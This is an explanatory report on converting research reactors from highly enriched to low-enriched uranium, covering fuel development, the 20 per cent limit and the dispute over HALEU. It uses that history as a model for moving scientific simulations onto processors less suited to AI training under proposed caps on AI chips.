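# Converting research reactors from highly enriched uranium as a model for scientific computing under limits on AI chips

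## Research reactors, scientific computers and the idea of conversion

A research reactor is a nuclear reactor run to produce neutrons rather than electricity. Physicists aim the neutrons at samples to learn how atoms are arranged and how they move, engineers use them to age reactor steel quickly, and hospitals depend on radioactive isotopes made in these reactors. Many research reactors ran, and some still run, on highly enriched uranium (HEU), which a government or a terrorist group could also make into a bomb. In 1978 the United States began a programme to switch them, without harming their scientific work, to low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is far less useful for weapons. This change of fuel is called conversion.

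Scientific computing may one day face a similar problem. Some researchers want governments to restrict the chips that companies use to train the most capable AI models, but scientists use the same chips to simulate the climate, new materials and much else. Could simulations then move to processors that work well for science but poorly for training large AI models? The reactor programme has worked on a similar swap for nearly five decades, and some conversions have stalled.

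Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily, and enrichment raises that share. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 per cent or more uranium-235, and much research-reactor fuel was enriched to about 93 per cent. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) is anything below 20 per cent. Converted reactors use fuel enriched to about 19.75 per cent, which recent American documents call high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU.

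### What the reactors do

The main measure of what a research reactor offers is its neutron flux, the number of neutrons that cross a unit area each second. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) shows that the flux users need varies enormously. Teaching needs so little that any working reactor will do, and trainee operators can practise handling abnormal conditions that no power station would allow.

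Low power is also enough for neutron activation analysis, in which neutrons make a sample slightly radioactive and the energies of its gamma rays identify the elements it contains. Archaeologists use it to find out where a pot came from, and forensic laboratories use it too. A medium flux can turn a few of the silicon-30 atoms in a crystal into phosphorus, which gives very uniform semiconductors for high-power electronics. Making medical isotopes takes a higher flux, on the order of 10^14 neutrons per square centimetre per second, because they decay within hours or days and the reactor has to make them faster than they are lost. The most important is molybdenum-99, whose decay product, technetium-99m, is used in more than 80 per cent of diagnostic procedures in nuclear medicine.

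Only a few reactors have enough neutron flux for the most demanding jobs. A nucleus must capture several neutrons in quick succession to become californium-252, which engineers use to start up reactors, so output rises more than proportionally with the flux. If it rose with the fourth power, for example, a reactor that lost a tenth of its flux would lose about a third of its californium output. In 2016 only two reactors in the world produced the isotope: the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and SM-3 in Russia. Tests of materials are nearly as demanding. A steel that must last 60 years in a power station needs three years of irradiation even at 20 times the station's flux.

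Neutron beams are the other demanding use. Neutrons pass easily through metal containers and reveal light atoms such as hydrogen, which X-rays barely detect. Researchers have used them to track lithium ions inside a working battery and to determine the atomic structure of the first high-temperature superconductor. The signal depends on the number of neutrons and the amount of material they hit. Recent studies of magnetic layers a few nanometres thick involve very little material, so researchers do them at the strongest sources.

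Other machines can do some of a research reactor's work. Particle accelerators make some medical isotopes, and spallation sources, which knock neutrons out of a heavy metal target with a proton beam, match a high-flux reactor in many beam experiments without any enriched uranium. But the National Academies found that no other source could take over all of the reactors' work, so closing them instead of changing their fuel would have meant losing some of it.

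### Why they used HEU, and why that worried governments

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, reached a maximum power of 200 watts in 1942. Within 20 years designers had raised the average neutron flux by nearly nine orders of magnitude, and the National Academies credit the availability of HEU for much of that increase. Fuel with more fissile atoms per cubic centimetre allows a smaller core, which concentrates the neutrons produced at a given power in less space. Flux stopped rising in the mid-1960s at roughly 10^15 neutrons per square centimetre per second, because beyond a certain power density no coolant could remove the heat.

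By then HEU had spread widely. Under Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower-era programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries, the United States supplied fuel as well as designs. The HEU from Venezuela's only reactor, RV-1, left the country only in the spring of 2026, long after RV-1 had stopped running as a reactor, according to dpa-AFX's *US Removes Highly Enriched Uranium From Venezuela's Closed Reactor* (2026). Other HEU reactors were on university campuses, including those of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Missouri.

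Governments feared theft or diversion of highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel, especially fuel that had spent little or no time in a reactor, since heavily used fuel is so radioactive that it is dangerous to handle. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, still cites the risk that stolen HEU could be used in an improvised nuclear device as a reason for conversion.

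### The programme since 1978

The Ford and Carter administrations looked to scientists for a technical answer, and in 1978 the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme (RERTR) began. Its stated goal was to make LEU usable in research reactors without significant penalties in experimental performance, operating cost, reactor modifications or safety. This goal made the quality of the science one measure of the programme's success.

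Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois has done much of the engineering, and its specialists have helped convert dozens of reactors in the United States and abroad. Ghana's reactor changed fuel in 2017 and Nigeria's in late 2018, which ended the use of HEU in Africa's 11 operating research reactors. *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* (Nunez, 2020) reports that by July 2020, 71 reactors in nearly 40 countries had converted and another 31 had shut down permanently. *The Final Stretch* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2020) reports that 33 countries, plus Taiwan, had no HEU left, and that 15 of these had reached that point since the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010.

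The programme has changed its name and its place in the bureaucracy more than once, and the NNSA now runs it. The latest official total is 111, which NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) announced on 1 December 2025. The total counts reactors that closed as well as those that changed fuel. Its last two entries are different cores of one facility, the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, a small reactor whose fuel researchers can rearrange to test designs. NNSA (2024) counted the first core as number 110 a year earlier.

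Reactor conversion is still going on. In September 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026) reported that Belgium's nuclear research centre had submitted a safety assessment to its regulators, a step towards running its powerful BR2 reactor on lower-enriched fuel.

### What scientific computers do, and why they contain AI chips

A scientific computer, in this comparison, is a large machine that researchers use to solve equations nobody could work through by hand. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, assigns each box a temperature, a pressure and a wind, and uses the laws of physics to compute those values a few minutes later. The machine repeats this step until the forecast reaches the following week. Models of burning fuel or exploding stars work the same way with different equations. Because each step starts from the rounded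 results of the previous one, small errors can build up. Many of these programs therefore use a 64-bit number format (FP64), which keeps about 16 decimal digits.

For decades scientific computers relied on general-purpose processors. Laboratories then moved most of the arithmetic to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of identical calculations at once and do more work per watt. AI developers adopted GPUs too, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs do well. AI calculations can use much less precise numbers, of 16 bits (FP16) or fewer. As AI companies became the biggest customers, chipmakers devoted more of each new design to low-precision arithmetic, which led to AI accelerators such as Nvidia's H100.

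A laboratory that wants a new supercomputer therefore buys mostly from a product line designed for other customers. Oak Ridge, home of the High Flux Isotope Reactor, also runs Frontier, a supercomputer with tens of thousands of GPUs made by Nvidia's rival AMD. Some scientists want the chips' AI features because they train neural networks on simulation results. The rest get those features as a by-product of buying the fastest hardware on sale.

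### What a cap on AI chips would mean

A cap could limit how many AI chips factories make, how many an owner may gather in one place without supervision, or what owners do with them. One proposal, detailed enough to test the idea against, combines the second and third approaches. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff regard artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for it does not exist and call their numbers best guesses.

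The limits on use concern training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A tighter ceiling of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. These limits don't directly restrict simulation, because the draft defines a training run as a computation that optimises an AI's parameters. A climate model could therefore use 10^25 operations without breaking any rule.

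The limit on hardware, by contrast, depends on what a machine could do. It is measured in H100-equivalents, which are based on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 990 trillion FP16 operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a task together. Owners could keep covered clusters only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor.

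Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working back from the training limits. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so 16 running at half that speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster would need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

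The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, uses almost the same definition but leaves out the paper's limit on the chips' memory. Both versions list examples of covered clusters, ending with "every supercomputer". Taken literally, that phrase would cover even a supercomputer with no AI accelerators, so a laboratory could not avoid inspection by replacing its accelerators. Scher and colleagues explain that they rely on total capacity because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

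The draft also does not limit the number of chips that factories make. Production could continue wherever inspectors can track the output, and a supercomputing centre could keep its accelerators under monitoring. The case for conversion is stronger under a harsher regime, which Scher and colleagues consider but do not propose. They write that critics might object that a country with thousands of chips could break the agreement and build a dangerous AI before others could react. If governments instead decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scientists would then lose their accelerators even if they accepted monitoring, and would need a different kind of machine.

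### The comparison, and who has made it

Reactor conversion aims to keep supplying scientists with neutrons while using uranium that is less useful for making a bomb. The equivalent for a supercomputer would be to keep running scientific simulations on processors that are less useful for training frontier AI models. The counterpart of low-enriched uranium would be a processor with strong FP64 performance and weak low-precision performance, if one can be built and sold at an acceptable price. However, a thief must take highly enriched uranium out of a reactor site and turn it into a weapon elsewhere, whereas a supercomputer's operators could train an AI model on it without moving any chips.

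*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and several treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, a physical input that governments can track. The analogy also has critics. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, for example, points out that people can copy technical knowledge without limit, whereas uranium is finite. Hatz replies to such objections that a comparison can teach something even where the two cases differ.

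Her review does not mention the conversion of research reactors, and nobody appears to have published a proposal that uses it as a model for scientific computing. The closest proposal may be Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 framework "Chips for Peace", which combines domestic regulation of frontier AI, shared benefits, and restricted access to chips for countries that do not join. O'Keefe modelled it on Atoms for Peace, the programme that sent HEU to Venezuela.

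## The 20 per cent limit and the denser fuel that made it workable

Atoms for Peace began under a stricter rule than the one that later let HEU reach Venezuela. In August 1954 the US National Security Council recommended supplying research reactors abroad with fuel "of less than weapons grade", but no official had decided which enrichments that phrase covered. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a definition in a memorandum later that year. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the 20 per cent limit to that memorandum.

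Hafstad had information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos that uranium enriched to 10 per cent suited no practical weapon, so he considered it safe in any quantity. He thought the danger of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent depended on the amount. He estimated that a one-kiloton explosion would take at least 2.3 kg of uranium at 93 per cent, or 31 kg at 20 per cent. He warned that the formula behind these estimates was of limited use at low enrichments and that a bomb made from 20 per cent uranium would demand "the utmost ingenuity", but he still wanted to keep each country's total below the amount the formula gave. He accepted enrichment as high as 20 per cent because reactors at that level would need only 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235 than American reactors used, would cost little more and would be almost as useful.

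The cap on quantity failed first. Hafstad had expected most foreign customers to want very small reactors, but American vendors sold several 5-megawatt models whose cores typically held 20 to 30 kg of uranium at 20 per cent, so one refuelling was enough to break the cap. In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade fuel. It shipped almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 alone and almost 18 tonnes in all by 1978. The conversion programme that began that year restored the 20 per cent limit but not the cap on quantity. By 1980 the experts in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study led by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), were going well beyond Hafstad's claims and calling 20 per cent "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use.

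### Why low enrichment makes a bomb harder

A lump of uranium can sustain a chain reaction only if enough of the neutrons from each fission cause another fission before they escape or something else absorbs them. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can do this. In low-enriched uranium most of the atoms are uranium-238, which captures some neutrons and slows others down, so the critical mass rises steeply as enrichment falls. In *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, Glaser (2006) calculated that a bare sphere of uranium metal has a critical mass of 53 kg at 93 per cent enrichment, 185 kg at 45 per cent and 782 kg at 19.75 per cent. At about 6 per cent and below, no amount of bare uranium metal can sustain a chain reaction.

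Mass is not the only difficulty. The simplest kind of nuclear weapon, the gun type used at Hiroshima, fires one piece of uranium into another, which takes about a millisecond. Uranium-238 atoms occasionally split spontaneously and release neutrons, and if that happens while the pieces are coming together, the reaction starts too early and the device fizzles. Glaser calculated that the chance of one critical mass going a millisecond without such a release is 97.5 per cent for weapon-grade uranium, about even at 45 per cent enrichment, and 1.4 per cent at 19.75 per cent. A crude gun-type bomb is therefore out of reach for anyone who holds only LEU.

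An implosion weapon uses explosives to squeeze its material about a thousand times faster than a gun-type weapon assembles it, so stray neutrons matter much less. But the chain reaction grows more slowly in LEU than in highly enriched uranium, so fewer generations of fission occur before the device blows itself apart. How usable LEU is in an implosion bomb is therefore a matter of degree, and experts still disagree about it.

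### Why going lower brings no further gain

Lowering the limit from 20 per cent to 5 would reduce the danger from the uranium but leave more plutonium in the spent fuel. When uranium-238 captures a neutron in a reactor, it turns in a few steps into plutonium-239, which is itself a bomb material, and the lower the enrichment, the more uranium-238 the core contains. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, likens the two risks to a see-saw.

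Glaser quantified this for a typical 30-megawatt reactor that runs 300 days a year and uses up 40 per cent of its uranium-235. He kept the amount of uranium-235 per cubic centimetre of fuel constant so that the fuels would perform alike, and estimated the value of a year's fresh and spent fuel to a bomb-maker in critical masses, reduced for poorer material. For an unskilled bomb-maker, who can build only a gun-type device and cannot use plutonium, he reduced the value according to the chance that a millisecond passes without a stray neutron. For a skilled one, who can build an implosion device and extract plutonium, he reduced the uranium's value according to the speed of its chain reaction.

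| Enrichment (%) | Uranium needed a year (kg) | Plutonium made a year (kg) | Worth to an unskilled bomb-maker | Worth to a skilled bomb-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 30.6 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 3.90 |
| 70 | 40.2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| 45 | 61.6 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 91.1 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 19.75 | 135.6 | 1.07 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 254.6 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 463.4 | 3.02 | 0 | 0.76 |

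The risk from a skilled bomb-maker is lowest when fuel is enriched to between about 15 and 20 per cent, where it is nearly 90 per cent lower than with weapon-grade fuel. Below that range, plutonium makes up most of the danger. Glaser concluded that the 20 per cent limit was a reasonable and even optimal choice, and he criticised the designers of new reactors who were then considering enrichments between 20 and 50 per cent.

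The minimum is shallow, however, and the difference between 10 and 20 per cent is too small to mean much in a model that, as Glaser says, rests on simplified assumptions. The stronger reason for preferring 20 per cent is that less enriched fuel needs a higher density of uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235. Fuel at 10 per cent needs 9.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, against 4.8 at 19.75 per cent. At 5 per cent it needs 19 grams, the density of solid uranium metal.

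Glaser's result also depends on the bomb-maker's enrichment capacity. With a small enrichment plant, the minimum moves below 20 per cent as capacity grows, and with a large enough one it no longer matters whether the fuel is LEU or HEU, because the owner can enrich either to weapon grade. Glaser answers that a country with that much capacity does not need to divert research-reactor fuel that inspectors are probably watching, since it could start from undeclared natural uranium.

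### The dispute over large quantities

Hafstad's forgotten cap on quantity returned to the debate in June 2024, when Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons lies well under 20 per cent if a bomb-maker has enough material. They were concerned about a new generation of power reactors that would run on HALEU, which is uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. Research reactors use it in modest amounts, but many of the new designs need hundreds or thousands of kilograms each. The US government was funding more than ten such concepts.

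Kemp and colleagues estimated the yield of a HALEU bomb with the simple Serber-Bethe-Feynman formula. They concluded that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred to about 1,000 kg at 19.75 per cent could match or exceed the 15 kilotons of the Hiroshima bomb. They conceded that stray neutrons could reduce the yield. But reactor-grade plutonium emits about 300 times as many neutrons as HALEU at 15 per cent, and the United States has exploded a device made from it. They also cited J. Carson Mark, the former head of weapon design at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable down to 10 per cent.

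Kemp and colleagues argued that the 20 per cent line in American security rules, which exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below it, is a loophole left over from a time when nobody used much HALEU. They warned that a country with an unrestricted supply of HALEU would be only days from a bomb. They asked the weapons laboratories for a fresh review and proposed limiting the enrichment of power-reactor fuel to 10 to 12 per cent. Failing that, they wanted large quantities of HALEU to receive the same protection as HEU, which requires guards to prevent a theft rather than only detect it early.

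Cosgrove and Read (2024) replied in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* that the formula does not apply to such material. It assumes, roughly, that the chain reaction runs at a constant speed and finishes while the uranium is still fully compressed. In HALEU the reaction is so much slower that the uranium may begin to spring back before enough fissions have occurred. Used anyway, the formula would also predict a yield of about 50 kilotons from ten tonnes of uranium at 6 per cent, which they took as a sign that it was being applied outside its valid range. They also quoted further testimony from Mark, who had said that such a bomb was possible "on paper" and that the penalties in design were "quite tremendous".

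Cosgrove and Read also thought that almost no one had examined the drawbacks of a lower limit. Fast reactors, which don't slow their neutrons down, need uranium enriched above 12 per cent. Under the proposed limit they would either disappear or switch to plutonium, and it isn't clear that this would make anyone safer. Some small high-temperature reactors would also become unviable. Kemp and colleagues had called the economic consequences modest for many designs, but the source they cited was a workshop on reactors of a few megawatts.

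The main question is how much a slow chain reaction reduces the material's usefulness in a weapon, and the answer makes a large difference to Glaser's earlier figures. A year's fresh fuel for his reactor, at 19.75 per cent enrichment, comes to 0.94 of a critical mass when a thick reflector surrounds it and sends neutrons back. He counted it as only 0.15, because the reaction grows at about a sixth of the speed it reaches in weapon-grade uranium. It is hard to settle in public whether that discount is too large or too small, since the relevant test data are classified. Cosgrove and Read accept this and support a review, but they do not support the presumption that it should lead to a lower limit.

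The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, sent *Science* an open letter about the article in September. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, announced that the agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report on the proliferation risks of HALEU. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which a co-author of the *Science* article co-founded, reported the announcement in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). Hruby said the risk depends on fuel quantity and fuel form as well as enrichment, which is closer to Hafstad's position than to the single enrichment limit of 1980. In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), Lyman, another co-author of the *Science* article, examines how much HALEU should trigger the strictest protection.

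The argument matters less for research reactors than for power stations. Several hundred kilograms would last Glaser's 30-megawatt reactor more than two years, and many research reactors are far smaller. But conversion increases the amount of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent that reactor sites receive and store, and a revived cap on quantity would affect the largest sites.

### Fitting the uranium into the same space

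The 20 per cent limit left fuel engineers with an awkward sum. A reactor runs on uranium-235, so a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel plates that operators load as one piece) must contain at least as much of it after conversion as before. The National Academies set out the arithmetic. Going from 93 to 19.75 per cent divides the share of uranium-235 by 4.7, so the assembly needs 4.7 times as much uranium. It then needs more again, by a penalty factor of between 1.2 and 2.0 that varies from reactor to reactor:

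mass of LEU = mass of HEU × (93 / 19.75) × penalty

Replacing one kilogram of HEU takes between 5.6 and 9.4 kg of LEU. Hafstad's 1954 estimate that LEU would need 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235 corresponds to the low end of that range.

Most of the penalty comes from the extra uranium-238. A kilogram of fuel enriched to 93 per cent contains 0.07 kg of it, and the 4.7 kg of LEU that replaces that fuel contains about 3.8 kg, more than 50 times as much. Uranium-238 absorbs slow neutrons that would otherwise have split uranium-235. Other elements in the new fuel can also absorb neutrons. Molybdenum, which the densest fuels contain, captures ten times as many slow neutrons as the aluminium in older fuels. Some operators also plan to run their reactors at higher power after conversion to make up for lost flux, which burns uranium-235 faster, so the reactor needs more of it to last as long between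 refuellings. The sum leaves out the plutonium that forms and fissions in the fuel, which offsets a little of the loss.

A bigger core would have held the extra uranium, but it would have spread the neutrons more thinly and disturbed the beam tubes and irradiation positions that scientists had built around the old one. Engineers could not freely change the shape of the fuel either. In the typical plate that Glaser modelled, the uranium-bearing layer, called the meat, is 0.6 mm thick, with 0.38 mm of cladding on each side and a 2.2 mm gap for coolant between plates. Operators have decades of evidence that water flowing through gaps of that width carries off the heat, and keeping the gaps the same leaves the safety calculations unchanged.

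The remaining option was to change the meat. Designers could thicken it slightly by thinning the cladding, as they did for a small reactor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, which converted in 2007. The National Research Council's *Progress, Challenges, and Opportunities for Converting U.S. and Russian Research Reactors* (2012) reports that an extra 0.1 mm of meat let the operators meet their target of ten years' running with 13 fuel assemblies instead of 17. That was far from enough for reactors that placed heavier demands on their fuel, so their meat had to hold more uranium per cubic centimetre.

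### From aluminide to silicide

Nearly all plate fuel in 1978 was dispersion fuel. Manufacturers mix particles of a uranium compound into aluminium powder and roll the mixture, called the meat, flat between sheets of aluminium alloy. The aluminium between the particles is called the matrix, and it holds the plate together and conducts heat away. Particles can fill at most 50 to 55 per cent of the meat. Beyond that, plates become harder to make, and the matrix no longer controls how they respond to heat and stress. At that limit, the only way to add uranium is to choose a compound that contains more of it.

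Two dispersion fuels were in common use when the conversion programme started. One contained uranium aluminide, at up to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre (gU/cm3), and the other uranium oxide, at up to 1.3. Both had been adequate with HEU because reactors needed little of it. A third fuel, an alloy of uranium and zirconium hydride, served the TRIGA reactors common at universities and held only 0.5. The programme's engineers first raised the uranium densities of these fuels with LEU to their practical limits of 2.3 for the aluminide, 3.2 for the oxide and 3.7 for the TRIGA alloy.

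The international evaluation of 1980, quoted in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, put the density of commercially available fuel at 1.4, with 2 possible after development and 3 over a longer period. Its experts still thought that advanced fuels could eventually let 90 per cent or more of research reactors convert.

Uranium silicide did better than that forecast. The compound, which has three uranium atoms for every two of silicon, holds more uranium in each particle. The programme qualified it at 4.8 gU/cm3, meaning that irradiation tests had shown the plates to be fit for licensing. This is almost exactly the density at which 19.75 per cent fuel matches the uranium-235 in an HEU plate of 1 gU/cm3, the typical density of the 1970s. Medium-power reactors in Japan (1994), the Netherlands (2006), South Africa (2009) and Poland (2012), among other countries, converted to silicide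 fuel. Russian engineers took a similar approach with their own oxide fuels, at 2.5 and 3.0 gU/cm3, for Soviet-designed reactors in countries such as Hungary, Vietnam and Uzbekistan.

Denser fuel can also allow enrichment below 20 per cent. The French reactor OSIRIS ran from 1980 on Caramel fuel, which held 9 gU/cm3 at 7 per cent enrichment, before it switched to silicide in 1997.

But dense fuel helps HEU users as well. The FRM-II reactor near Munich, which started up in 2004, combined the silicide that the programme had developed for LEU with uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which gave it an exceptionally compact core. The programme had no way to restrict the silicide to LEU, so anyone who could still get HEU could use it to widen the performance gap that LEU had to close.

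### Uranium-molybdenum and the plates that swelled

By the end of the 1990s, the reactors still waiting to convert were mostly high-performance ones. Engineers estimated that most of these needed a uranium density between 6.5 and 8.5 gU/cm3, and later calculations raised the figure to about 9 for most of the American reactors. Silicide fuel could not reach these densities, since even 6.5 would have required particles to fill 60 per cent of the fuel meat.

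Uranium metal is much denser than any of its compounds, but only one of its crystal forms, the gamma phase, stays stable under irradiation. Adding molybdenum preserves that form but also captures neutrons. Developers settled on 7 or 9 per cent molybdenum by weight for dispersion fuel, which can reach 8 to 8.5 gU/cm3. To increase the density further, they had to replace the fuel particles with a thin foil of solid alloy, containing 10 per cent molybdenum and sealed inside aluminium cladding. This monolithic fuel holds between 15 and 16 gU/cm3.

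The dispersion fuel looked promising at first. Argonne's small test samples, or mini-plates, survived 6.0 × 10^21 fissions per cubic centimetre of fuel. Over the same period, the French atomic energy commission irradiated full-size plates in the OSIRIS reactor in the IRIS-1 test, and they thickened by an acceptable 70 micrometres or so.

Two harder tests followed, IRIS-2 in OSIRIS and FUTURE in Belgium's BR2, and both failed in 2003. They ran at power densities of 20 and 30 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, compared with 12 in IRIS-1, and the plates bulged abruptly before reaching 2.5 × 10^21 fissions. This bulging, called pillowing, is dangerous because it narrows the channel that cools the plate. The plate can then overheat, break open and contaminate the reactor.

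Microscopy showed that the alloy particles had reacted with the aluminium around them. The reaction formed a weak layer at the surface of each particle, where large voids opened, and the fuel meat lost the strength to hold the plate flat. Researchers re-examined some of the earlier mini-plates and found the same process at an early stage, but those plates had been too small to pillow. The encouraging results from IRIS-1 had also been misleading, partly because the test ran at lower power and partly because it used ground powder, the only kind available at the time. The jagged ground particles resisted bulging better than the round ones in later tests, but the alloy is too ductile to grind on an industrial scale.

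Researchers added a few per cent of silicon to the aluminium, which slows the reaction, and coated the particles with silicon or zirconium nitride to keep the two metals apart. Both helped, and plates now lasted to about 4.5 × 10^21 fissions per cubic centimetre. Soon after that point, the swelling accelerated again, even in coated plates with hardly any reaction layer. The leading explanation in 2016 was that the alloy's crystal structure breaks down into finer grains, and researchers planned to heat-treat the powder beforehand so that the grains start out larger. The fuel that had passed testing by then was good enough for the high-flux reactor in Grenoble, but it fell well short of the 6.8 × 10^21 that would have covered all four of the European reactors under study.

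### One fuel in America, several in Europe

The American and European programmes drew different conclusions from the same material. The United States decided to develop only the foil and use it in all its high-performance reactors. Some of these reactors need more uranium than any dispersion can hold, so they had to use the foil, and using it in the others too would spread the cost of one production line over every customer. Two reactors, the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, account for over 80 per cent of the research-reactor fuel that the American manufacturer, BWXT, sells. If they bought their fuel elsewhere, the price per plate for the university reactors would rise steeply.

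The foil avoids the reaction that ruined the dispersion plates because a layer of zirconium separates the alloy from the aluminium. Early foil plates without this layer tended to come apart. By 2016 tests suggested that the foil could survive 8 × 10^21 fissions per cubic centimetre, about as many as LEU fuel can ever produce. The foil is hard to make, however. A manufacturer casts an ingot, covers it with zirconium, seals it in a steel can, rolls it hot and then cold, cuts it to size and bonds it to its aluminium cladding under heat and pressure. Since the foil's density is fixed, a designer can adjust the amount of uranium in a plate only by changing the foil's thickness. The design for the University of Missouri's reactor uses four thicknesses, from 0.23 to 0.43 mm, to keep parts of the core from running too hot.

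Oak Ridge's reactor is hard to supply with a fuel meant for every reactor. Its fuel plates are curved, the fuel layer inside them tapers towards the edges, and they contain a neutron absorber that evens out the reaction as the fuel burns. The standard process for making foil plates cannot produce that shape, so the "one fuel for all" needed a separate development programme for one of its two biggest customers. BWXT estimated in 2014 that Oak Ridge's fuel would cost 81 per cent more to fabricate than its HEU fuel, while Idaho's would cost about the same. Both estimates assumed that the factory would waste no more foil than it wastes HEU, which nobody had shown.

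In Europe, reactor operators and the French fuel manufacturer CERCA formed a consortium called HERACLES and worked on several fuels. Their first choice was dispersed uranium-molybdenum, which was dense enough for every European high-performance reactor except FRM-II and resembled what CERCA already made. They kept a denser version of silicide as a backup and pursued the foil only for FRM-II. The contrast with the United States is partly due to funding, because the French regard research-reactor fuel as a business that has to cover its costs, whereas the US government pays for its development as a public good. The European approach reduces the risk that one failure will leave every reactor without a suitable fuel, but each fuel has fewer customers to share its costs.

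### Where each fuel stands in late 2026

Approval of a new fuel is slow even when nothing goes wrong. For each test, engineers must make the plates, irradiate them for six months to a year or more, wait six to nine months for the radioactivity to fall, and cut them open to examine them. The National Academies estimate that each test takes two to four years. A fuel needs several tests, each harder than the last, before regulators spend a further one to three years reviewing it.

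| Fuel | Uranium density with LEU (gU/cm3) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminide dispersion | 2.3 | Qualified |
| Oxide dispersion | 3.2 | Qualified |
| TRIGA alloy | 3.7 | Qualified |
| Silicide dispersion | 4.8 | Qualified, widely used in medium-power reactors |
| Denser silicide dispersion | above 4.8 | In development for European reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum dispersion | 8 to 8.5 | In development for European reactors |
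| Uranium-molybdenum foil | 15 to 16 | In final irradiation tests, ahead of an application for approval |

The status of the last three comes from NNSA's web page *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*. The page was still online in May 2026, but its text is probably older, since its count of converted or closed facilities is two short of the latest total. Dix (2024), speaking for NNSA, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in February 2024 that the foil's final series of irradiations would take about four more years and that the two agencies had agreed to cooperate on qualifying the fuel. If that schedule has held, the tests will end in early 2028. If the regulators then take one to three years, they could approve the foil between 2029 and 2031. Oak Ridge's version may well be approved later.

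In Europe, BR2 seems to be the furthest along, given its operator's recent submission to the Belgian regulators.

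## A limit for processors: use for science against use for AI training

Engineers converting research reactors kept the amount of uranium-235 in each fuel assembly roughly constant and tried to bring the uranium's enrichment below 20 per cent. Engineers converting a scientific computer would keep its simulation speed constant and try to lower some number that tracks its usefulness for training AI. The best candidate is total processing performance (TPP), which American export rules already use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840.

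### What each kind of work needs

FP64 keeps 16 decimal digits, the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven, and FP16 keeps about three. AI training can use low-precision numbers because it adjusts the AI's parameters in a huge number of small, noisy steps, and most rounding errors are negligible next to the noise. Shorter numbers also save space on the chip, because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits. About 16 FP16 multipliers fit in the space of one FP64 multiplier.

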